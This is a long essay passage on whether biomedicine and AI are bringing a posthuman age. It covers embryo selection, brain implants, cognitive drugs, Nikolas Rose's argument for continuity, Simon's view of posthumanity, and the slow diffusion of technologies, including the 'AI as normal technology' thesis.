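### The best of five embryos

Parents can also influence their children's inherited traits without gene editing. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height, and couples who use IVF can have their embryos scored and choose among them. By 2025 American companies were offering such predictions for intelligence as well as for disease.

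The expected gain depends on two numbers:

expected gain = *E* × *s*

Here *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted trait among siblings, and *E* is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is likely to exceed the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, *E* is the expected maximum of that many random draws. For five embryos it is

*E* = ∫ 5*x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁴ d*x* ≈ 1.16

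where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below *x*. For ten embryos *E* is 1.54, so doubling the number of embryos increases the gain by only a third.

For the spread, let the score have a correlation *r* with IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. Across the population, predicted IQ then has a standard deviation of 15 × *r*. Siblings share much of their inheritance, and only half of the genetic variance lies between children of the same parents, so

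*s* = 15 × *r*/√2

| Correlation of score with IQ | Gain from best of five | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.4 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Published scores for intelligence mostly fall in the first two rows. The last row is a ceiling that assumes a perfect score for a trait in which the combined effects of separate variants explain half of the differences between people. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the same assumption in 2014 when they calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add 11.5 points.

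The calculation assumes that all five embryos are healthy and that the chosen one leads to a birth, which often isn't the case in IVF. It also assumes that the parents choose by the score alone, and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. For intelligence, it usually predicts sibling differences less well, because it partly reflects the effects of growing up in a certain kind of family. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants. The true gain from five embryos is therefore probably below 3.7 points at present.

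Even that gain would be hard to notice in one child. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen child would have a higher IQ than a sibling from an unselected embryo only about 60% of the time. When Ehud Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families in 2019, the grown child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

Small shifts matter more for rare diseases. Suppose 1% of people develop a disease and a score explains a tenth of the differences in susceptibility. Choosing the embryo with the lowest risk out of five would then cut the risk by about half, to slightly under 0.5%, but about 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

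Embryo selection cannot produce a child outside the human range in one generation, because the parents could have had the same child by chance. Larger changes would need many rounds of selection, perhaps by growing eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos. Scientists have not yet grown eggs and sperm this way in humans.

### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces come closest to the merger that Kurzweil predicts. They read electrical signals from neurons, and a computer translates the signals into actions. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, counted 21 participants in its trials in January 2026. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials in which people control a computer or a robotic arm, or turn thoughts into words. It also lists a planned trial to restore vision. All these trials are for people who have lost a function through paralysis, disease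 or injury.

Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, moves a cursor with his mind. In 2024 Neuralink reported his speed as 8 bits per second. Engineers measure this by asking a user to pick out targets on a grid:

speed = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − wrong selections)/time

On a grid with *N* = 900 squares, each correct choice is worth 9.8 bits, so 8 bits per second means about four correct choices every five seconds. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Arbaugh had recovered most of the speed of a healthy person's hand. This is a remarkable result for someone paralysed below the neck, but it gave him no advantage over healthy people.

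Speech interfaces have made similar progress. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly, getting about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, decoded about 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy from a man with motor neurone disease. People normally talk at around 160 words a minute. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial can now be heard in a copy of their voice from before the illness.

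A faster connection between brain and computer might not make anyone cleverer. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argued in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, whether they are typing, talking or solving a puzzle, although their senses take in far more. If the limit lies in the brain's processing, an implant could bypass a damaged spinal cord without speeding up thought. An implant would then have to do some of the processing itself to exceed the human range, and the trials so far have not attempted this.

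### Drugs and tools for thinking

Drugs that improve thinking in healthy people are much older than brain implants, and their effects are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, by 0.21. They found no clear benefit from amphetamine. Someone at the 50th percentile would rise to the 55th with modafinil and the 58th with methylphenidate.

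Some of that benefit may come from effort rather than ability. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people these three drugs and a placebo on separate occasions, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On the drugs, people tried harder and took longer but made worse choices. Those who did best on the placebo tended to decline the most. Drugs like these can help someone who is tired or easily distracted, but they don't show progress towards posthuman intelligence.

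AI tools have changed what people can do far more than drugs have. Whether people who use these tools count as enhanced depends partly on whether a tool can be part of a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person always carries it, trusts it and consults it as easily as others remember. An AI assistant could meet these conditions for someone who uses it all day.

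One way to test the idea is to take the tool away, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more in practice than those without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam that they took alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These results do not settle the matter, because people who wear glasses also see worse without them, although glasses do not weaken the eyes and the wearer still does the seeing.

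It seems more useful to ask what the person still contributes. If an architect and an AI system together design a better building than either could alone, the architect has arguably been enhanced. Someone who asks an AI system for a proof and receives one is no better at mathematics. As systems need less help, more of their use will be of this second kind. The tools would then increase human power but not human intelligence, which is closer to Good's forecast than to Huxley's.

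### Has AI sped any of this up?

AI has clearly helped at the laboratory stage. In August 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In cell cultures, the new versions increased signs of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. Speech implants depend on AI more directly, because they use neural networks to interpret brain signals and language models to choose the most likely words.

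The best example among drugs is rentosertib, developed to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule, and went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, which usually takes several years. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial still took 12 weeks per patient, plus recruitment time, and larger trials have to follow. AI shortened the early research but not most of the time needed for testing, as one would expect from the calculation about Amodei's compressed century.

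These AI systems have had no measurable effect on length of life yet. The European death rates that Bonnet and colleagues analysed end in 2019, before any of them existed, and a treatment that entered trials in 2026 could hardly change national figures before the 2030s. A rise in the number of treatments that succeed in large trials would be a better early sign, since AI could easily produce many promising candidates that later fail.

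By the end of 2026, medicine had made the most progress in repairing inherited faults, including with a treatment designed for one child in months, and in restoring movement and speech. Embryo selection offers a gain of a few IQ points at most, and drugs offer less. Average life expectancy is still rising, but at between a tenth and a sixth of longevity escape velocity, which is a gain of one year per year. No treatment in these areas has taken anyone clearly beyond the human range, so the record supports a forecast of gradually improving medicine much more strongly than one of a gradual transition to posthumans.

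## Nikolas Rose's argument for continuity alongside change

In *The Politics of Life Itself* (2007), published long before the first made-to-order gene therapy, Nikolas Rose argued that biomedicine was changing human life without bringing a posthuman age. He reached this conclusion by studying how the life sciences were changing the way people understand themselves, which experts they listen to and what they will pay for, rather than by assessing treatments.

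### The argument in steps

The introduction to the book contains an argument against epochal claims, which are claims that the present divides one historical age from another. Rose does not number his steps, but one can reconstruct them roughly as follows:

1. Many commentators, some hopeful and some frightened, say that biotechnology has brought us to the edge of a new age.
2. These visions influence what people invest in, regulate and hope for, so anyone studying the present has to explain them and cannot simply treat them as evidence about the future.
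3. The changes in biomedicine come from several pathways, each with its own past.
4. None of these pathways is, on its own, a fundamental break.
5. So a good account of the present maps continuities as carefully as changes.
6. And we should not expect a "posthuman future".

Premise 1 is easy to support. The phrase "posthuman future" recalls the title of a 2002 book by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who feared the future that transhumanists hoped for. Premise 2 is also plausible. A company developing a gene therapy needs investors to believe in it years before it works, so a vision of the future can change events even if it is false. This doesn't show that the vision is false, since some forecasts attract the money that makes them come true.

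The human genome is a useful example for premise 3. The scientists who produced the draft sequence relied on almost fifty years of molecular biology, even though its announcement in 2000 looked like a beginning.

Step 5 follows well enough, but step 6 doesn't. Premise 4 concerns each pathway on its own, whereas several modest changes can together produce something that none would produce alone. Rose himself says the pathways may create something new as they intertwine. He offers step 6 as a suspicion about the future. He expects many small changes that people will soon take for granted, after which things will not be quite the same again. The argument is therefore mainly about how to describe the present.

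### The five pathways

Rose gives the pathways rather forbidding names, but the ideas are fairly simple. Each also has an obvious precedent.

- Molecularisation: biologists and doctors picture life at the level of molecules, which they can isolate, alter and move from one organism to another. Doctors were already treating people with insulin from animals in the 1920s, decades before anyone knew its structure.
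- Optimisation: doctors try to secure the best possible future for people who may not be ill, as well as curing those who are. Vaccination has done this since the 1790s.
- Subjectification: people come to understand themselves in a new way, in this case as biological beings, and act on themselves accordingly. Patients who share a gene may form a group and campaign together, as patients with the same disease did before them.
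- Somatic expertise ("somatic" means "of the body"): new specialists, such as genetic counsellors, advise people on how to manage their bodies. Rose compares some of them to pastors looking after a flock.
- Economies of vitality: companies and investors treat the processes of life as a source of profit. Farmers have traded breeding animals for far longer.

Statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, show how the five can combine. A laboratory measures a molecule in the blood of someone who feels well. A doctor explains the risk, the person starts to think of themselves as someone with high cholesterol, and a company sells them a daily pill for thirty years. Each part of this has some precedent, but no healthy person lived this way in 1900.

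The sociologist Mark Carrigan posted several extracts from Rose's book in February 2012. One of them, in *The transformation of bodily normativity* (Carrigan, 2012), concerns optimisation. Rose writes that some norms people once thought were laws of organic life have moved "into the field of choice", at least in the wealthy West. He adds that choice also brings demands. Once a person can lower a risk, other people may blame them for not doing so. This view is less cheerful than the transhumanist one, in which a new option is generally a gain.

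### From the inner self to the brain

Subjectification is the pathway for which Rose makes his boldest claims, so it is a good one to follow from past to present.

People have explained moods by the state of the body since at least the time of the ancient Greeks, whose doctors blamed melancholy on an excess of black bile. According to Rose, people in Western societies came in the twentieth century to think of themselves instead as having a deep inner world. In an extract that Carrigan (2012) posted, Rose describes this inner world as the supposed source of all our desires and the place to look for the secret cause of our troubles. Psychotherapists offered to help people explore it.

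Rose thinks this deep space began to flatten out over the following half-century. Psychiatrists had drugs for psychosis from the early 1950s, and Prozac reached American patients at the end of the 1980s. More and more people mapped their moods onto the brain and its chemistry, becoming what Rose calls "neurochemical selves", in a passage Carrigan (2012) also reproduces. As the mind came to be seen as simply what the brain does, psychiatrists stopped distinguishing between organic disorders, which have a visible cause in the body, and functional ones, which do not.

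Explanations based on bodily substances have returned in a new form, and people are still expected to examine themselves. A person who would once have searched their childhood for the cause of their unhappiness now keeps a record of sleep, medication and mood. Both what they examine and who tells them what to look for have changed.

The new self-understanding didn't depend on the chemistry being correct, either. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed decades of research and found no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression, but by then many people had been attributing their sadness to low serotonin for years.

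Rose seems to have overstated how far the flattening went. In *Neuro* (2013), he and Joelle Abi-Rached argue that ideas about the brain have not replaced other ideas of what a person is. People who take antidepressants still see therapists and talk about their childhoods. This correction helps his general argument, because a new way of thinking that adds to older ones is a better example of continuity alongside change than one that replaces them.

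In an extract quoted in *Explaining personhood in the neuroscientific age* (Carrigan, 2012), Rose describes "a shift in human ontology", by which he means a shift in "the kinds of persons we take ourselves to be". Ontology is the study of what exists, so the phrase can sound like a change in kind, but in Rose's account people are the same sort of animal as before and understand themselves differently. When singularity forecasters speak of a new kind of being, they mean something that would exist whatever anyone thought about it. Much of the apparent conflict between Rose and those forecasters comes from this difference.

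### A threshold without a new age

Rose is sceptical about epochs, but he accepts that much is new. He says that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the politics of life was mostly about health, meaning births, deaths, epidemics and sewers. In the first half of the twentieth century, many governments worried about inheritance and tried to improve the national stock, in the worst cases by sterilising or killing people. The politics of life today is about our growing ability to control and reshape the vital capacities of human beings. Rose thinks we have crossed a threshold in this respect, and that an "emergent form of life" is taking shape.

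Rose uses "form of life" to mean a shared way of living and of thinking about life, not a new species. The title of his chapter on it ends in a question mark.

This is consistent with his claim that no pathway contains a fundamental break, because small changes can add up. Without denying that life has become different, Rose rejects both the idea that there was one decisive event and the idea that something other than a human being is about to take over.

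A more serious problem is that Rose offers no way to measure the threshold, so a reader who thinks we crossed it in 1953, or haven't crossed it yet, would find little in the book to settle the matter.

### Foucault and Savage on epochs

Rose takes much of his method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote histories of madness, prisons and sexuality. In a 1983 interview in *Politics Philosophy Culture*, Foucault says that treating the present as a moment of rupture, completion or returning dawn is one of "the most harmful habits" of modern thought, and admits that he had done it himself. He thinks people should be modest enough to accept that history does not end and begin again in their own lifetimes. They should also recognise that their own time is very interesting and needs careful analysis, because it is "never quite like any other".

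An interviewer raised the idea with Foucault that reason was only one grand story among others, and that people were now breaking free of it. Foucault replied that he saw many transformations in the forms of reason but no collapse. Rose says much the same about biomedicine and human nature.

For Foucault, such history had a partly practical purpose. Things that seem necessary, such as the way a society treats its criminals, came about through chance encounters and a fragile history, and people can undo them because people made them. He was therefore interested in the past mainly because it shows that the present could be different, not as reassurance that things will stay the same.

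In "Against Epochalism" (2009), the British sociologist Mike Savage criticised how sociologists in Britain think about change. Carrigan (2014) quotes a later passage in which Savage refers back to that article and lists some of the new worlds that social scientists have announced: globalised, post-modern, neo-liberal, informationalised, cosmopolitan. Savage thinks this way of thinking leads to an almost constant search for the next epoch. In his later definition of epochalism, which appears in Carrigan (2022), in *The temporal ontology of modernity*, the mistake is to bundle a period under one overarching term and then use that term to give the period its coherence.

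Savage's criticism could extend to "the singularity", although it was not about machine superintelligence. Chatbots, mathematical proofs, data centres and brain implants are rather different things with different histories. They look like parts of one event partly because people have a word for the event.

The definition is awkward for Rose too. He uses "the politics of life itself" as an overarching term for the present, and his sequence of health, inheritance and then control looks quite like a series of epochs. He could reply that the periods overlap, because the older concerns are still with us and his pathways did not all begin together. They do overlap, which makes his history less epochal than Fukuyama's, although the difference is one of degree.

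### "All too human"

Rose came closest to the subject of AI in *Questioning Humanity*, a book he wrote with the sociologist Thomas Osborne (Osborne and Rose, 2024). The book covers developments in AI and its limits, what distinguishes people from other animals, the prospect of extinction through climate change and the possibility of alien civilisations. Other scholars have called for a posthuman ethics, but Osborne and Rose reply that people are still "all too human". They want the social sciences to adopt a "naturalistic humanism" and attend to inequality and injustice, which they regard as the real and immediate challenges.

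The "naturalistic" part appears earlier in Rose's work. In *The Human Sciences in a Biological Age*, Rose (2013) reminds social scientists that humans are animals, who are born, live, sicken and die. He notes that this idea became associated with determinism and fatalism in the later twentieth century. A naturalistic humanist, as Osborne and Rose use the term, would accept the biology and still care about what is distinctive in human life.

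One limit on what this tells us about a singularity is that "posthuman" has another meaning in the humanities. The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon points out in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* (2018) that most scholars there use "posthumanism" for a criticism of placing humans at the centre of everything. Posthumanists in this sense are ordinary people with a new ethics, and they need no new technology. Someone can reject their ethics without taking a view on whether engineers will build a mind that surpasses ours.

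The claim that "we remain all too human" is about people, so it could be true even in a world with superintelligent machines. The book came out in June 2024, so its discussion of the limits of AI needs more updating than its discussion of human beings.

Osborne and Rose's preference for immediate problems also needs a separate argument, because even someone who thought a rupture quite unlikely might want a few people to prepare for it, just as people insure their houses.

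### Does the argument prove too much?

Anyone who looks for continuity will find some, and if every possible future contains it, finding it cannot count against a rupture. After the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs, the surviving animals still breathed oxygen and laid eggs, but that would be a poor reason to call the event a continuation of earlier trends.

Some illustrative numbers make this clearer. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a rupture is under way. They then find a continuity that they would certainly have found without a rupture and would have had a 95% chance of finding with one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rupture becomes

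(0.20 × 0.95)/(0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.19

so they have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the continuity is more specific, with a 90% chance of appearing without a rupture but only a 30% chance with one:

(0.20 × 0.30)/(0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.08

This time the probability falls by more than half.

Rose could answer that novelty is just as easy to find. The sociologist Graham Crow, whom Carrigan (2014) discusses, warns that people who concentrate on what has changed lose sight of "underlying continuities". Carrigan adds that people often fail to notice momentous changes, and that other changes seem momentous at the time but much smaller later. These points are fair, but by themselves they show only that we learn as little from looking for novelty as from looking for continuity.

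A better answer is that some claims of continuity are specific enough to be tested. In 1856 Alexis de Tocqueville argued that France's centralised administration, which people took for an achievement of the Revolution, was largely the work of the kings before it. Other historians could check this in the archives without denying that the Revolution mattered. Rose's claim that people still treat self-examination as a duty is also testable, since one can imagine a society in which they had stopped. The claim that there are always continuities is too general to test, so it carries no weight as evidence.

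### A rule of method and a forecast

"Look for continuities" is good advice for a researcher whether or not a rupture is coming, so it can't be used to predict whether one will occur.

Foucault would agree. In the same interview, he says that a description of the present never has the force of "because this is, that will be". His method may even count against Rose's hunch. Foucault ended *The Order of Things* (1966) with a wager that "man" might one day disappear like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. As Simon explains, this is less of a prophecy than people often suppose, because Foucault meant the human as an object of knowledge, which scholars began to study in a particular way at a particular time. His point was that something that arose in history can also disappear. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can hardly take the permanence of the human for granted.

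Rose could reply that he never claimed to have proved anything about the future. He says he aims to unsettle confident pictures of the future by showing that it is open. He can still suspect that no posthuman age is coming, as long as this remains a suspicion, because an open future could also be a posthuman one. His method is therefore a reason to ask people who announce a new age for more evidence, but not to be confident that they are wrong.

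### From biomedicine to machines that do research

All five pathways depend on people to study the molecules, take the drugs, give the advice and invest the money, so the pathways cannot move much faster than people do. Unlike a better AI system, which can help to design its successor, a patient who receives a gene therapy does not go on to design the next one.

Rose did not discuss this difference in 2007, but he could say that AI also has several pathways with their own histories, including chip manufacturing, electricity supply, the writing that models learn from and property law. Visions of AI's future also attract money, as they do in biotechnology. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) makes a different argument for continuity, close to Farrell and Shalizi's. It is about what the models are, whereas Rose's is about how change happens.

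Some parts of Rose's scheme extend to AI better than others. The economic pathway carries over almost unchanged, because the value of AI companies depends heavily on hopes for systems that do not exist yet. Subjectification also carries over, since people who once talked about their brain chemistry may come to describe their minds as if they were language models. Expertise is harder to extend, because Rose's experts are people who have authority because others recognise their training. If machines made the discoveries, checked them and advised the patient, the main role of humans in this pathway would be to receive advice.

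So the extension works as long as people set the pace of AI research. They still largely did at the end of 2026, because they chose the problems and nobody had shown that the feedback loop could sustain itself. This might change, and although Rose's method could help someone notice the change, it gives no reason to think it won't happen.

### Simon: a story that loses its main character

Simon thinks that looking for continuity is a mistake in this case. His argument begins with the idea of history. Following the historian Reinhart Koselleck, he says that in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries the German word for history, *die Geschichte*, stopped referring to many histories and came to mean one course of events that contained them all. This single history needed a single subject, and philosophers gave that role to humanity.

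Kant, Condorcet, and Marx and Engels each described one humanity that changes over time but remains the same humanity throughout, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Kant wrote in 1784 that human capacities could develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. Condorcet thought that the improvement of human faculties had no limit except the lifetime of the Earth. Marx and Engels saw history as a series of class struggles that would end in a society without classes.

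Scholars of gender and colonialism later objected that this "humanity" had often meant Western men. They divided the single grand history into smaller ones, but the subjects of those histories were still human. Simon argues that posthumans would replace the human subject. No single subject would persist from humanity to posthumanity, so there would be "only change without continuity". He cites David Roden's disconnection thesis as the best example of this view.

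If Simon is right, Bostrom, More and other transhumanists misunderstand their own movement when they present it as the heir of the Enlightenment. The movement's FAQ gives two definitions, and Simon finds a different aim in each: improving the human condition, which Condorcet would have welcomed, and overcoming fundamental human limitations. The Enlightenment promised to develop a potential that people already had, whereas a posthuman would exceed anything that humans had the potential to be. Simon therefore warns against "domesticating" such prospects by treating them as the latest stage of an older history. He accepts that this account is legitimate, but thinks it is safe and easy, and likely to distract people from what is new.

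This is partly right. A writer who starts with Prometheus and ends with brain implants has already decided that the implants belong to a familiar story. Rose's second premise, that visions of a new age are part of what we must explain, doesn't commit him to that conclusion, but it could encourage a reader to group every new vision with the old ones and stop paying attention to it.

The larger claim is less convincing. Simon says that posthumanity challenges "the very possibility of historical narratives". But earlier in the article he leaves open whether a historical narrative must have a central subject, and relies on the weaker claim that it typically needs one. That doesn't show that a narrative without one is impossible. Biologists tell the story of how apes became humans, and readers follow it easily even though it ends with a different central subject from the one it began with.

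Rose also has the reply that if people in the West acquired a deep inner self and then partly exchanged it for a neurochemical one, the human subject was never as constant as Simon's argument needs it to be. Noema's *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* unintentionally supplies another example. It argues that the modern idea of the human rests on a sharp distinction between people and machines that first appeared in the 1630s, and that AI now undermines that distinction. If so, people who lived before the 1630s had some other idea of the human, and we still write their history as part of ours. Psychiatrists who equated the mind with the workings of the brain had also been weakening the distinction from the human side for decades before anyone talked to a chatbot.

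Simon could answer that all these people were members of one species who could have learned each other's languages and raised each other's children, while a posthuman might have nothing like this in common with us. This answer seems fair for a machine that nobody raised, but weaker for More's posthumans, who begin as ordinary people and change in stages. Simon says that humanity would not be posthumanity's past, but a 300-year-old posthuman who remembered her human schooldays would surely disagree.

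### What evidence could decide

Rose and Simon contradict each other less than they first appear to. Simon writes about the *prospect* of posthumanity and does not predict that posthumans will arrive. Both study what people now say about the future, and they disagree about whether such talk is new.

Historians could investigate Simon's claim that older visions described the fulfilment of a long process, while newer ones describe a sudden event unlike anything before it. They could collect forecasts from the 1780s, the 1890s and the present, and ask readers who don't know the dates to sort them into processes and sudden events. The best-known recent forecasts don't all match Simon's description. Vinge's singularity fits it well, but Kurzweil extends trend lines from the distant past and More expects a series of stages.

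The question of whether a rupture will actually happen needs evidence of another sort. People who extend Rose's view to AI could make it testable by naming some continuities now and checking them in, say, twenty years:

- people choose the goals of AI research;
- new medicines need trials in human volunteers;
- AI systems are property and cannot own any;
- specialists can understand, at least in outline, why a new technology works.

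If one of these failed, Rose could reasonably treat it as one more change with a history of its own, but if all four failed within a few years, it would be hard to say what had continued. If all four survived, that would support extending Rose's view, but it wouldn't refute Simon, whose claim is about what posthumans would mean for history if they came.

We could still test Simon's claim separately if anyone passed clearly beyond the human range. They might describe their earlier lives as their own, which would make humanity part of their past, or they might find those lives as foreign as we find the life of a fish. For machines that were never children, the answer depends on whether we count their builders as their ancestors, which no observation can settle.

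## Invention and use: why powerful technologies have spread slowly

Nikolas Rose offers no way to measure how far biomedicine has changed life. Historians of technology approach such questions fairly simply, by counting what people use. In *The Shock of the Old*, the British historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that a history of technology in use differs from a history of inventions in its timeline and in the technologies at its centre. He studied the world since 1900, so applying the method to AI goes beyond his work.

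### Judging a technology by its use

Edgerton suggests that the flight of an experimental unmanned ramjet could also have been reported as an aeroplane from the 1950s launching a machine that went a little faster than test pilots did in the 1960s. This is less exciting than news of a speed record, but just as accurate.

Times Higher Education's *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance*, a review of Edgerton's book, mentions the bicycle, the horse and the spinning wheel as things people kept using for much of the twentieth century. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, took more than 600,000 horses, although lorries had existed for decades. Edgerton also objects to the assumption that people who don't adopt the newest technology must be stupid or backward. The older technology was often cheaper or more reliable.

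The historian of science Steven Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, describes the story that Edgerton attacks, in which every so often an innovation such as the steam engine or the computer starts a new age. If old and new technologies always overlap, the date of an invention is a poor dividing line between ages. This supports Rose's doubts about epochal claims better than his own examples do, because other historians can check the counts.

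A technology's importance depends not only on how many people use it but also on how well they would have managed without it. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railways, since boats and wagons could have carried much of the freight. By the same test, an AI system that drafts a routine email matters very little, however many people use it. One that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis would matter much more to mathematics, because mathematicians have not managed to prove it without such help. A theorem also needs proving only once, so the number of users would reflect almost none of that importance.

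### From one steam engine to many motors

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known study of the delay between a new technology and its benefits. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he asked why electricity took so long to make American factories more productive. Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, but the large gains in manufacturing came in the 1920s.

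A typical factory in 1880 had one steam engine. It turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected this shaft to machines and, through holes in the floor, to shafts on other storeys. All the shafts turned whenever any machine was working. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, regardless of their place in the order of production.

Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. Later they adopted group drive, dividing the machines into groups that each had a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

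Suppose a factory has 40 machines that need 5 horsepower each, and that friction in the shafts and belts takes another 60 horsepower whenever they are all turning. Group drive splits this friction equally between four groups. If we ignore losses inside the motors, the factory needs the following horsepower:

| Arrangement | All 40 machines running | One group of 10 running |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine with one system of shafts | 260 | 110 |
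| One electric motor with the same shafts | 260 | 110 |
| Four motors (group drive) | 260 | 65 |
| Forty motors (unit drive) | 200 | 50 |

The first change saved no power, and even the later savings were not the main benefit. If power makes up 3% of a factory's costs, for example, halving the power bill reduces total costs by only 1.5%.

The larger gains came when owners redesigned the factory. Without shafts to support, a building could have one storey and a lighter roof, with skylights, and cranes where the belts used to be. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the production steps, and one machine could break down or be moved without stopping the rest.

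An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to rebuild for electricity right away. If factories last 40 years and owners electrify only when they rebuild, 2.5% of factories change each year and half have changed after 20 years, even if every owner understands electricity perfectly. David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half some 20 years later. Engineers and managers also needed years of trial and error to learn what a good electric factory looked like.

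Electric motors spread slowly, but their effect was substantial. Manufacturing productivity rose by about 5% a year in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

### Four stages with different speeds

David's study is one of the main models for *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic effects will take decades.

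Their argument depends on separating four things. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, including changes to companies and laws. The table's examples of AI coding come from slides Narayanan made for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
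|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Computing power, and researchers crowding into popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI in it | Reliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn and to change habits |
| Diffusion | Software made to fit each user | Reorganising companies and changing rules |

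Even the first two stages can differ greatly in speed. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because a car can't crash a million times to learn.

Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, found its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, accurate in its own tests, but the tool missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and hospitals to remain cautious because of failures like this.

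The number of people who use a technology can also greatly overstate its effect, because many of them may use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The essay estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive.

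Max More thinks much the same obstacles would slow the singularity. Edgerton might not accept this scheme, however. The reviewer David Hochfelder notes that Edgerton thinks historians have tied technology too closely to "diffusion", as well as to "invention" and "innovation". One can see why, because a scheme that follows an invention as it spreads treats everyone who hasn't adopted it as late, even though some may keep an older tool because it suits them.

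### What the claim of normality became

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct some misreadings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it improves rapidly, and they do not predict that it will stop improving. They therefore thought that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their main point is that benefits and harms occur when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology itself. They admit that many readers find this "almost tautological".

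They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

By July 2026 the claim had a clearer condition. In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was right "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for example through AI improving itself. He distinguished four achievements that people tend to conflate: AI that builds its successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them implies any of the others, and no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

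His evidence includes a study of reliability. An AI agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten at any task. Standard tests don't distinguish between the two. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability, such as whether an agent can tell when it has failed. Across models released over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

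Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. Factories that attached an electric motor to the old shaft had similarly limited gains. The calculation assumes that AI can't do the other two thirds of the work, which is the part of the argument most likely to go out of date.

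In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL to study the obstacles between AI and its effects. In a slight change of position, they now say that after identifying an obstacle, such as the years a clinical trial takes, the next step is to ask whether people can make the trial faster. This is sensible, but the forecast that AI's effects would take decades assumed that such obstacles would mostly stay in place, so it will become less accurate if STABL succeeds.

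### Replies from people who expect more speed

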